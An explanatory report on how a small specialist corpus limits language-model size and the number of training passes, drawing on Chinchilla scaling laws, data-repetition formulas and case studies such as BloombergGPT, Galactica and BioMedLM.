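# Training language models on scarce specialised text: how a small corpus limits model size and training passes

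## How text, model size and computing power are linked

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a large body of writing, called a corpus. During training, the program predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve later predictions. The best-known models are trained on trillions of words of general web text. Some developers instead want a model for one field, such as medicine, law or finance, or for one language, and there is often much less of this text than the available computers could process. The size of model that such a corpus can support depends on how text, model size and computing power are related, which researchers have measured in some detail.

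The unit of text is the token, usually a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that one token corresponds to about 0.8 English words on average. A corpus's unique tokens (U) are the tokens it contains, each counted once. Training tokens (D) are all the tokens a model processes during training, including repeats. One complete run through the corpus is called a pass, or epoch, so after R passes, D = U × R. For example, four passes through a corpus of 10 billion unique tokens give 40 billion training tokens.

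A model's size is its number of parameters (N), the numbers adjusted during training. In this report, a model's quality means its loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.3 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about one in ten. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training (the validation loss) because a model can overfit, which means it learns details of its training text that do not carry over to other text. When this happens, the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling.

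Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A simple approximation ties it to the other two quantities:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, explains the factor of six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A finished model only has to predict, so using it takes roughly 2N operations per token.

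### The Chinchilla law

Suppose the compute budget is fixed. Since C ≈ 6ND, a model twice as large can read only half as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which split gives the lowest loss. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

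$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The formula is called Chinchilla, after the model built to test it. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term, A/N^α, is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third, B/D^β, is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

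With these numbers, doubling the model at a fixed budget cuts the size penalty by 21% and raises the text penalty by 21%. If the model is tiny, its size penalty is the big one and the trade pays. If the model is huge and has read little, the trade loses. Somewhere between lies a minimum, at the point where a further small shift gains on one term exactly what it gives up on the other (in symbols, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β). Here is the formula worked out for a budget of 3×10^19 FLOPs:

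| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 million | 80 billion | 1,280 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 2.96 |
| 250 million | 20 billion | 80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.79 |
| 375 million | 13.3 billion | 36 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| 500 million | 10 billion | 20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 5 billion | 5 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 2.83 |
| 4 billion | 1.25 billion | 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 3.08 |

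The split with the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and the usual rule puts it at about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table shows the minimum at 36 because the formula's printed constants give a higher ratio, which also rises with compute. Fitting that formula was one of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. In the other two, they read the best model size more directly off their training runs, for instance by fixing nine budgets, training models of many sizes at each and finding the bottom of each U-shaped loss curve. Those methods found that the best N and the best D grow almost exactly in step as compute grows, and they give 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore treat 20 as a calibration from real runs, not as a result derived from the coefficients. The discrepancy hardly matters at this budget, since the losses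 at 20 and 36 differ by less than 0.005.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at large scale by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Later checks mostly support the ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts disagree with its own architecture descriptions by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three readings of those counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. *Skaling* (2026), however, reports that the best ratio falls as compute grows in a separate set of runs. At 2×10^25 FLOPs, ten times beyond the data, it puts the best ratio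 between 20 and 40, while a Chinchilla-style fit to the same runs gives about 380. The disagreement mostly concerns very large budgets, but if the falling trend is right, small budgets would call for somewhat more than 20 tokens per parameter, and so for somewhat smaller models.

The constants also depend on the text and the model architecture. A corpus of court judgments is unlikely to have the same E or B as a web crawl, so the ratio of 20 is only a rough starting point for a specialist corpus.

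### What happens when the text runs out

All of this assumes that every training token is new, so the D in the formula stands for fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, where they describe their setting as the "infinite data regime", and again among their limitations, since none of their runs got through the whole corpus even once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a broader law with a separate term for overfitting. It reduces to Chinchilla's law under certain conditions, including that the model trains on its text only once and that overfitting is negligible. A developer with a small corpus and plenty of computing power is likely to violate both of these conditions.

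At 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 10 billion tokens, read once, supports a compute-optimal model of 500 million parameters. Training it takes 6 × (5×10^8) × 10^10 = 3×10^19 FLOPs, which is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' projections of 1.9×10^19 FLOPs for 400 million parameters and 1.2×10^20 for 1 billion. A single data-centre GPU that sustains 350 trillion operations a second, a realistic pace for recent hardware, would finish in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 took 1.8×10^19 FLOPs, according to the research institute Epoch AI. For GPT-6 Astra, Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27, about thirty million times the compute in this example.

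Almost anyone who can rent a few GPUs has more compute than one training pass over this corpus can use efficiently. Suppose a developer has ten times as much, 3×10^20 FLOPs. With unlimited text, the 20-to-1 split would give a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.46 according to the formula. With only 10 billion tokens, all the extra compute has to go into model size, which gives a 5-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.55. This is still better than the small model's 2.79, but the text penalty remains 0.65, so no model, however large, could get below 2.34 in a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for a corpus of 300 trillion tokens and found that enlarging the model alone gives at most the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before progress levels off.

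If the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, the compute worth using for one pass through a corpus grows with the square of the corpus's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 0.3 × D², where C is compute in floating-point operations and D is corpus size in tokens. A corpus one tenth the size therefore needs only one hundredth of the compute.

### Training beyond 20 tokens per parameter

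Many recent models were deliberately trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) include both in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They hold quality fixed and minimise total compute, counted as 6N operations per training token plus 2N per token in use, where N is the number of parameters. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, saves 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text saves 28%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026)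 reaches a similar conclusion for models that generate many attempts at each question, which multiplies the compute needed to run them.

Small models keep improving when they are trained on far more text than is usual for their size. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on text without repeats, and the loss of their 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than a scaling law fitted at ordinary ratios would predict.

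Developers now train language models on far more tokens per parameter than they used to. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, Llama 2 7B had 286 and Llama 3 8B had about 1,875. Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so their ratio depends on which parameters are counted. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, and at 400 counting only the active ones. Among models whose parameters are public, the ratio of tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

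The more tokens a model is trained on per parameter, the smaller the model a given corpus can support. Ten billion tokens are enough for 500 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, but only 35 million at the ratio used for Llama 2 7B. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion tokens to be compute-optimal and 2 trillion to match Llama 2 7B. A hospital group or law publisher that wants a small model because it is cheap to run therefore wants the kind that needs the most text for its size.

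### How much text there is

In Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of human-written public text that is good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), or earlier if they train far past the compute-optimal ratio. The estimate depends on assumptions about which text is useful and how often it can be reused. The group's 2022 version had high-quality text running out by 2024. The date moved because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages are as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and evidence that models can benefit from training on the same text several times, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The 300 trillion figure therefore includes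 an allowance for repetition.

Specialist corpora are much smaller than general-purpose ones. Epoch AI's dataset figures, which mix words and tokens, put the corpus for SciBERT, an early model for scientific papers, at 3.3 billion and the corpus for Meta's science model Galactica at 110 billion. The finance model BloombergGPT had 530 billion, though a good part of that was general text. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 had 36 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, SciBERT's corpus would support a model of about 165 million parameters, Galactica's 5.5 billion and Qwen3's 1.8 trillion.

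Even large languages also differ in how much text they have online. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. A small share of the web can still be a lot of text. According to Epoch AI's notes, the developers of Skywork-13B had assembled about 3 trillion tokens of Chinese by 2023. The web has far less text in a language with a few million speakers, or on a branch of medicine, so developers run out of it years before anyone exhausts the general supply.

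Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who uses the Chinchilla law to convert that growth into lower loss assumes, often without saying so, that the training text grows about 2.2-fold a year, which keeps the ratio of text to model size constant. General datasets have grown faster than that, at 3.7-fold a year. The stock of published case law in one country grows far more slowly, so the same forecast would overstate how much a model trained on it can improve.

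A developer with more compute than the text can use has several options, which can be combined. The simplest is to train a smaller model and leave the remaining compute unused. Another is to make more passes over the text, which raises D but leaves U unchanged. The model learns less from the second reading of a page than from the first, and the risk of overfitting grows, so developers often strengthen restraints such as weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. They can also mix the domain text with abundant general text, in which case they must choose the domain share (h), the fraction of training tokens that comes from the specialist corpus. Or they can continue training an existing general model on the domain text, which is called continued pretraining and takes advantage of the trillions of tokens someone else has already trained the model on. The last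 resort is to create more text, usually by having another model write or rephrase it.

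## How builders of specialist models chose a size

Few developers of specialist models have published an explanation of how they chose a size. The fullest comes from Bloomberg, a financial data company that trained a model partly on its own archive. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the compute budget, the scaling-law calculation and the compromise the team made because it had too little text.

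### How Bloomberg arrived at 50 billion parameters

Bloomberg's budget was 1.3 million hours on A100 GPUs, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the period. To fit the model into the chips' memory, the team used activation checkpointing, which discards most of the intermediate results of each prediction and recomputes them when they are needed to adjust the parameters. The recomputation adds two operations per parameter to the usual six for each token. Only six of these eight operations count towards the C of the scaling laws, so the team multiplied its budget by 0.75. Each GPU sustained roughly 100 trillion operations a second, so the remaining 975,000 hours come to about 3.5×10^23 FLOPs.

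To turn this budget into a model size, Wu and colleagues took the best sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues had read off their training runs by two different methods, and fitted straight lines to them on logarithmic axes. The lines for one method are:

$$N = 10^{-1.004}\,C^{0.498} \qquad D = 10^{0.229}\,C^{0.502}$$

For Bloomberg's budget they give 53.0 billion parameters and 1.11 trillion tokens. The other method gives 49.8 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens.

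The Bloomberg team had only about 709 billion tokens. Of these, 363 billion came from financial text, mostly web pages from financially relevant sites, plus news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own journalism. The other 345 billion came from public collections of general text. The team could have added more general text, but it had no more financial text and wanted finance to make up at least half of the training. With a single pass through the data, this limited training to twice the financial total, or about 727 billion tokens, and the corpus was already within 3% of that limit.

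Wu and colleagues then chose the largest model they could train on all of the text while reserving about 30% of the compute for failures and restarts. They settled on 50 billion parameters (50.6 billion in the finished model).

The shortage of text reduced the number of training tokens but did not make the model smaller. Fifty billion parameters is about what the scaling law recommends for this compute budget when text is unlimited. On a fixed budget, a shortage of text pushes the model size up, as in the earlier example of a 10-billion-token corpus. Using the whole 3.5×10^23 FLOPs on one pass over 709 billion tokens would have taken a model of about 82 billion parameters, and using 70% of it a model of about 58 billion. Holding the other 30% in reserve, and then choosing a size slightly below 58 billion, brought the model back to the compute-optimal size. The shortage instead lowered the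 ratio of tokens to parameters to 14 in the plan, compared with the 21 to 24 recommended by the scaling law.

The finished model was trained on only 11 tokens per parameter. Training ran for about 53 days on 512 GPUs. After step 115,500, about 469 billion tokens into training, the team saw the validation loss flatten or rise. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to two thirds of its value, and later halved it twice. They also added dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during training to restrain overfitting. By step 146,000 they saw no further progress, so they stopped and kept an earlier version, which had been trained on 569 billion tokens, or 80% of one pass through the data.

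Repetition cannot explain the stall, because the run never reached a second pass. The Chinchilla formula predicts the loss would fall by only about 0.012 between 469 and 569 billion tokens, so a small fault in the training settings could have hidden the improvement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training might have helped.

Bloomberg could also have reached the recommended 1.1 trillion tokens by repeating some of its text. A half share of finance text would have been 550 billion tokens, or about 1.5 passes over the finance text, and a partial second pass is nearly as useful as new text. The other half would have needed about 200 billion more tokens of general text. With a single pass, finance text would have made up one third of the run. According to the Chinchilla formula, training on 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 569 billion would have lowered the loss by about 0.035,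 while doubling the number of parameters would have lowered it by only 0.02.

However, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would have used about 95% of the budget. With 30% held back, the same model could have been trained on about 810 billion tokens, which would have required only 1.1 passes over the finance text. By this estimate, the reserve accounts for more of the gap between 709 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens than the shortage of text does.

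### BloombergGPT against general models

BloombergGPT did well against general models of its own generation. On FiQA, a test of judging sentiment in financial news and posts, it scored 75, against 53 for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters and more than twice the training compute. Its lead over newer models did not last. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested OpenAI's two general models on the same kinds of task in mid-2023 and set the results beside BloombergGPT's published scores:

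| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 51 | 79 | 86 |
| Sentiment of news and posts (FiQA) | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 |
| Calculations over company reports (ConvFinQA) | 43 | 60 | 76 |

The last row gives accuracy and the others give F1, a score that combines the share of right answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. BloombergGPT outscored both models only at finding names. Its finance training may not explain that lead, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, also scored 61.

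Li and colleagues suggest that the two OpenAI models did better because they are larger. But OpenAI has not published the size or training text of GPT-4, and it trained both models further on human feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause. It is therefore little evidence about whether 50 billion parameters was the right size for Bloomberg's corpus. It is stronger evidence about Bloomberg's overall strategy, since a general model overtook its expensive specialist model on most of these tasks within months. According to *FinLoRA* (2025), FinGPT, made by adapting open general models to finance at a fraction of the cost, also overtook Bloomberg's model.

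### Sizes chosen for the user's hardware

Meta's science model Galactica has 120 billion parameters because that was the largest size its developers could run on a single server of A100 GPUs, and they wanted other researchers to be able to use it (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Their corpus held 106 billion tokens, less than one unique token per parameter, with 83% from scientific papers and most of the rest from code and reference works. They trained the model for 4.25 passes, or 450 billion tokens, which is still only 3.8 tokens per parameter.

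By the 6ND approximation, training Galactica took about 3.2×10^23 FLOPs, close to Bloomberg's starting budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 52 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Taylor and colleagues trained models of five sizes on this corpus, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Validation loss fell over four passes for all five, though for the two largest it sometimes levelled off or rose within a pass before falling again. The 120-billion-parameter model began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, when its loss rose on every type of text at once, and the team stopped training there. They also checked wider ability on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks and saw no sign of overfitting after four passes.

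The team suggests two possible reasons why repetition did so little harm: they had selected the text carefully, or there is more to learn from each token of scientific text. They did not test either explanation.

The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, did gain from its size. It wrote out 68% of 434 named equations correctly, against 52% for the 30-billion-parameter version trained on the same text. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, it scored 20% against the smaller model's 13%. These results do not settle whether 120 billion parameters was too many for the corpus, because the larger model also used four times the compute.

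BioMedLM is a small model from Stanford and the company Databricks. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (*BioMedLM*, 2024) wanted a model that a hospital could adapt on a single GPU and run on a laptop, so that patient data would never have to leave the building. They chose 2.7 billion parameters and trained only on abstracts and articles from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, which gave them 34.6 billion tokens. General models of that size are usually trained on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so the team trained on 300 billion, which took 8.67 passes through the corpus.

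BioMedLM's developers did not know beforehand whether so many passes over the corpus would help. The validation loss fell steadily until training ended, and results from early trials on medical tasks also improved. The model also beat GPT-Neo 2.7B, a general model of nearly the same size and design, on three biomedical question sets.

After further training on exam questions, BioMedLM scored 57% on the medical benchmark MedMCQA, while Galactica, with 44 times as many parameters, had scored 53%. The two teams prepared their models for the test in different ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of size. They do suggest that a model small enough to run on a laptop can be good enough for a narrow task if its developers train it for that task.

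### Models with a closed supply of text

Some recent projects cannot add general text. A historical language model, for example, must be trained only on text written up to a chosen year, because its users want to study how people wrote at the time or test what a model can predict without hindsight. Its developers cannot use modern web text or any existing model trained on it, so they can only digitise more old documents or work with what is available.

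Kocur (2026), whose *Wieszcz-XIX* is the smallest of these projects, states most explicitly that the size of the corpus limited the size of the model. Kocur collected Polish publications from 1800 to 1918, most of them scanned periodicals, and took everything that an Internet Archive search for that period returned. After cleaning and setting some documents aside for testing, 6.69 billion tokens remained. The largest of the three models has 349 million parameters, or 19.2 unique tokens per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio. Kocur trained it for two passes over the corpus.

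Compute was clearly not the limit. Training the 349-million-parameter model took about 2.8×10^19 FLOPs, nearly the same as the 10-billion-token corpus example in the previous section. It took 93 hours on one rented GPU and cost about $67.

The three models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, all read the same text for the same number of steps, so comparing their losses shows the effect of size. Going from 47 to 107 million parameters lowered the validation loss by 0.196, and going from 107 to 349 million lowered it by a further 0.232. The second pass through the text lowered it by 0.093 to 0.119, depending on the model. About half of that reduction came from the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls towards zero. A one-pass run would also have had this phase.

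Kocur concludes that adding parameters gained about twice as much as repeating the text. Adding parameters also took more compute, but it still gained more when the two smaller models were compared at similar compute. The 107-million-parameter model after one pass was ahead of the 47-million-parameter model after two. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

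These results also suggest that this corpus could have supported a model larger than 349 million parameters. The gain per doubling of size shrank from about 0.17 on the first increase in size to 0.14 on the second, but was still substantial. If the trend continued, another doubling would have gained about as much as the second training pass did. The 20-to-1 ratio is a guide to spending a limited compute budget, and a developer who has spent $67 may prefer to spend more.

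TypewriterLM is a larger project of the same type. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They describe the setting as data-constrained, but their main text gives no reason for the model's size. They made 2.59 passes over the corpus, for a total of about 140 billion training tokens, or 19.3 per parameter.

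*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with the same ratio, 20 training tokens per parameter. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In April 2026 it was the largest model of this type that its makers knew of. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it answered 56% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 43% for TypewriterLM and 51% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with only 1.55 billion parameters, trained on modern text.

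Although their supply of text is closed, Levine and colleagues estimate that they can expand their corpus to well over a trillion tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that would be enough for a model of more than 50 billion parameters.

Text in a small language can be nearly as scarce as text from before a cut-off date. In *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) gathered Kazakh text from 18 sources and kept just under half of the documents after cleaning, which left 9.0 billion tokens. Tukenov trained the largest of the four models, with 587 million parameters, for one pass over the corpus, or 15.3 tokens per parameter. Tukenov calls this model mildly undertrained and explains that more Kazakh text of sufficient quality was not readily available.

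A second pass over the same text would have doubled the ratio to about 31. At the reported speed of 577,000 tokens a second, the single pass took a little over four hours on eight GPUs, so a second would have needed little extra computing time.

The results for Kazakh are modest. On four-choice questions about Kazakh culture, the 587-million-parameter model scored 30%, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a multilingual model of similar size, scored 31.5%. Tukenov reports a clearer win on sorting texts by topic, but all four Kazakh models scored exactly 25.5%, even though three are much smaller than the largest, which looks more like the result of a fixed guess than of skill.

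### The cases compared

The table gives the largest model from each project. Unique tokens include general text where the developers used it.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Unique tokens (U) | Passes (R) | Training tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Stated reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 50.6 billion | 709 billion (363 billion finance) | 0.80 | 11 | 14 | Largest that could read all the text once with 30% of compute in reserve; also near compute-optimal |
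| Galactica | 120 billion | 106 billion | 4.25 | 3.8 | 0.9 | Largest that runs on one A100 server |
| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | 34.6 billion | 8.67 | 111 | 13 | Adaptable on one GPU, usable on a laptop |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 2.59 | 19 | 7.5 | None in the main text |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million | 6.69 billion | 2.00 | 38 | 19 | Corpus size, at about 20 unique tokens per parameter |
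| SozKZ | 587 million | 9.0 billion | 1.00 | 15 | 15 | Ratio reflects the Kazakh text available |

Unique tokens per parameter vary more than twentyfold, so these developers were not following a common rule for matching model size to corpus size. Some of the variation comes from their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens from the same text. Kocur used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and found that one of 32,000 would have shortened the corpus by a fifth, which would lower the model's 19 unique tokens per parameter to about 15. Bloomberg's tokeniser had a vocabulary of 131,072, and three other models' tokenisers would have split its finance text into 10 to 12% more tokens. Wu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well the scaling laws carry over from one tokeniser to another.

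Tokens also differ in quality. Using text from before 1931, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of scanned pages learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Kocur found nine of 20 sampled passages from the Polish corpus too garbled to correct, often because the scanning software had interleaved two columns of print. A model may therefore learn considerably less from billions of tokens of old newspapers than from the same number of tokens from PubMed.

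Developers who follow the ratio of 20 tokens to one parameter count tokens differently. Kocur divides the number of unique tokens by 20 to set the model's size, and does not count the second training pass. TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, matches the ratio only if repeated tokens count in full. Under Kocur's approach, its 54 billion unique tokens would support 2.7 billion parameters. Which approach is better depends on how much a model learns from tokens it has already seen, and the ratio does not account for this because it assumes text without repeats.

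## What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much repeated text is worth. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on English web text for up to 1,500 passes. In their main comparison, they kept the model size and compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters also scored about the same with up to four passes, and worse with more.

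The 0.5% gap in loss is small, but it corresponds to a larger difference in tokens, because at this scale a lot of extra text lowers the loss only slightly. According to the Chinchilla formula, training a model of this size on 12% less fresh text would raise its loss by about the same amount.

### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. They assume that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value, 1/R*, each time the model sees it again. Adding up the value of all the passes gives approximately

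$$D' = U + U\,R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as R passes over U unique tokens. It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The fitted value of R* was about 15, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For small R, D′ is almost the same as U × R. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the corpus.

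For a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Training tokens (billions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (billions) | Added by the last pass (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 160 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 160 | 0 |

Over two or three passes, repeated tokens are therefore worth almost as much as fresh ones. TypewriterLM's 140 billion training tokens count as about 136 billion fresh ones, and Kocur's two passes over 6.69 billion tokens count as 13.2 billion.

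Repetition also lowers the limit on loss described in the first section, which was 2.34 for one pass over 10 billion tokens. Four passes reduce the text penalty from 0.65 to 0.45, and 16 passes reduce it to 0.34. With unlimited passes, the penalty would approach 0.30 and the limit on loss would approach 1.99.

The ceiling is much less certain than the value of the first few passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) refits the same formula to four sets of training runs and gets values of R* from 7.5 to 24. Across that range, four passes over 10 billion tokens are worth 35 to 38 billion fresh tokens, but the ceiling varies from 85 to 250 billion.

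### When further passes raise the loss

In the effective-data formula, D′ can only grow or level off, so the predicted loss never rises. Real models can overfit, as Muennighoff and colleagues saw in their own runs. Their formula badly underestimated the final loss of models whose loss rose midway through training, such as one trained for 44 passes. They expected that suitable regularisation (methods that limit overfitting, such as weight decay) could prevent this rise, and they left the rise out of the formula.

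Lovelace and colleagues instead give overfitting its own term. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-pass runs alone. They then used it to predict the loss of the repeated runs as if every token were new, and took the difference between the measured and predicted loss as the cost of repetition. The simplest formula that described this cost was

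$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The third term counts every token in full, repeats included, so further passes keep reducing it. The last term adds a penalty that grows with each extra pass and with model size, and shrinks as the corpus grows. With ordinary weight decay, its coefficient P was 0.023, so each extra pass adds 0.023 to the penalty for a model with one unique token per parameter, but only about 0.001 for a model with 20. This helps explain why a few passes do little harm at ordinary ratios of text to model size.

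A more flexible version has four fitted constants:

$$\text{penalty} = P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

With ordinary weight decay, δ was 1.68, κ was 1.35 and γ was 0.64. Doubling the number of extra passes therefore multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by about 2.5. Doubling the corpus divides it by about 1.8.

The table applies these constants to a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, which is within the range Lovelace and colleagues tested. The last column uses the effective-data formula, refitted to the same runs (R* = 7.75).

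| Passes | Text penalty | Overfitting penalty | Loss with the overfitting penalty | Loss with the effective-data formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.11 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two formulas nearly agree up to four passes. After eight or nine passes, the overfitting penalty grows faster than the text penalty shrinks, and the loss rises. A developer who relied on the effective-data formula would keep training and end up with a worse model.

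On the repeated runs, the penalty formulas accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in loss (R²), compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. The gap was smaller on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, where the penalty formulas accounted for 94% to 96% and two versions of the effective-data formula for 84% to 87%. That test also included some long runs that the original analysis had excluded as outliers. With strong weight decay, the effective-data formula reached 95%, so it works reasonably well until overfitting sets in.

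Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the same problem in a separate set of runs. They compared each of 80 runs that repeated their text with a run of the same model that read the same amount of unique text once. In 21 of the 80 comparisons, the run with repetition ended with the higher loss, which the effective-data formula cannot produce for any value of R*.

### The value and cost of a repeat

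A developer who cannot get more text wants to know how much a model improves when it trains on the text they have several times instead of once. A developer who could buy or digitise more wants to know how much worse a model trained on repeated text is than the same model trained on the same number of fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong made both comparisons, measuring loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a tokeniser splits the text. For English, 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 on the per-token scale used above.

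Here are their results for three models trained on a corpus of 1 billion tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

| Parameters | Loss after one pass | Loss after four passes | Loss on 4 billion fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 1.134 | 1.067 | 1.061 | 0.81 |
| 252 million | 1.084 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 1.070 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.59 |

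To get the last column, Chai and Xiong estimated how many fresh tokens the model would need to reach the same loss in a single pass. They then divided the fresh tokens gained by the number of repeated tokens:

$$\text{value} = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Here U_eq is the equivalent number of fresh tokens. A value of 1 means repeats were as good as new text, and 0 means they added nothing.

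The largest of the three models improved the most from the three extra passes, by 0.091 bits per byte, compared with 0.068 for the smallest. It also fell furthest short of the improvement that fresh text would have produced. Researchers who make only one of these comparisons could therefore conclude either that large models benefit more from repetition or that they suffer more.

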